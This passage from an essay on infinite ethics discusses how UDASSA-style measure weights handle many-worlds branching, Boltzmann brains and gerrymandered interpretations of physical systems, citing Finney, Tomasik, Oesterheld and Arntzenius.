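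This conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. Finney credits this objection to Dai as well. If the universe splits in two at each event, 1,000 events produce $2^{1000}$ branches, and specifying ours takes 1,000 extra bits. The actual number of events is far larger, so a many-worlds universe would contribute almost nothing to anyone's weight.

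Finney offers two replies and finds neither very attractive. One is that most branches might somehow contain the same people, which he thinks may seem absurd but isn't impossible. A weaker version of this reply is more plausible, because a moment of experience doesn't depend on every quantum event. If only 100 of the 1,000 events affect it, $2^{900}$ branches contain the same moment, and their combined weight is $2^{-100}$ instead of $2^{-1000}$.

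Finney prefers the idea that most of our weight comes from universes where each event has a single result. But the program for such a universe also has to supply the results. If they are truly random, the program needs a bit for each event, which makes it enormous. Finney therefore needs a pseudo-random generator, a short program whose output only looks random. Our universe would then be deterministic, and even before the Big Bang, a short starting number would have determined every life on Earth. He admits that he knows of no truly coherent alternative to the many-worlds interpretation.

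His second reply suggests that the objection is really about randomness. A single world with 1,000 truly random events takes as many extra bits to specify as one branch out of $2^{1000}$, so many-worlds is at a disadvantage only against worlds whose apparent randomness comes from a short program. UDASSA therefore favours the hypothesis that some short program generates all quantum results. This prediction is striking but hard to refute, because failing to find such a program doesn't show that none exists.

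The loss of weight from branching may also matter less for ethics than for physics. It reduces the weight of everyone in our branch by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. Each new split halves the weight of later moments in any one branch, but it also doubles the number of branches, so the total weight of the future stays the same.

### Minds formed by chance

If the universe lasts long enough, particles may occasionally form, by chance, a brain with the same momentary experience as yours. Physicists call these *Boltzmann brains*. They would fall apart almost at once, but in an endless future they could outnumber ordinary brains without limit, and they would then make up most of an unweighted sum. Garrett describes this as part of cosmology's *measure problem*, which is how to define probabilities in an infinite universe. Proposed solutions use a cutoff so that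 only finitely many observers count. Some reasonable-sounding assumptions also imply, strangely, that we should expect to live in the earliest possible civilisation.

Location weights keep the influence of Boltzmann brains small. Suppose a universe has $P$ places and times, and a particular brain state arises by chance at each with probability $2^{-B}$. The universe then contains about $P \cdot 2^{-B}$ such brains. If each takes $\log_2 P$ bits to locate, each has a weight of $1/P$, and their combined weight is $2^{-B}$ however long the universe lasts. Ordinary brains exist relatively soon after the Big Bang, so a much smaller number can specify when they exist. If an ordinary brain takes 300 bits to locate, it outweighs all its chance copies combined if $B$ is more than 300. Billions of neurons would have to be in the right state by chance, so $B$ is presumably at least in the billions.

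Tomasik suspects that the probability of a Boltzmann brain forming per unit of time roughly equals the weight of a gerrymandered interpretation of a wall as his brain. He pictures the interpretation as a set of arrows from the wall's molecules to parts of his mind. If the arrows moved at random, they would occasionally all point to the right parts, just as randomly moving particles occasionally form a brain. He says he hasn't thought about this rigorously.

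The comparison works for a mental state that can be written as $B$ bits with no pattern. Chance produces those bits with probability $2^{-B}$, and a dictionary that maps unrelated molecules to them takes about $B$ bits to specify, so its weight is also about $2^{-B}$. If the bits have a pattern, the probability and the weight can differ greatly. Chance produces 1,000 zeros with probability $2^{-1000}$, but an interpretation that maps every molecule to zero might take only a few dozen bits to specify. A Boltzmann brain also needs its atoms in the right places, whereas an interpretation only has to produce the right computation. For both reasons, the interpretation's weight could be far larger than the chance of a Boltzmann brain.

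Tomasik also gives a practical reason to act as if he were neither a Boltzmann brain nor a pattern in a wall. A Boltzmann brain that decides to help someone falls apart before it can help, and the wall's molecules stop matching his thoughts at the next step. Only ordinary copies of him carry out his decisions. This is a good reason to plan as if he were an ordinary person, but it doesn't show that a Boltzmann brain's pain is unimportant.

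The pain of minds that form through random fluctuations could also make it impossible to compare our actions. Waving a hand today might change where and when every later fluctuation happens. Oesterheld's term-by-term comparison would then contain infinitely many random gains and losses, and the running total might never settle. *On infinite ethics* describes Arntzenius's modification of the expanding-region method, which compares the expected welfare at each location instead of the actual welfare. We have no idea which of two actions would lead to more pain at a particular place in the distant future, so the expected difference there is zero, and the comparison depends only on effects we can foresee.
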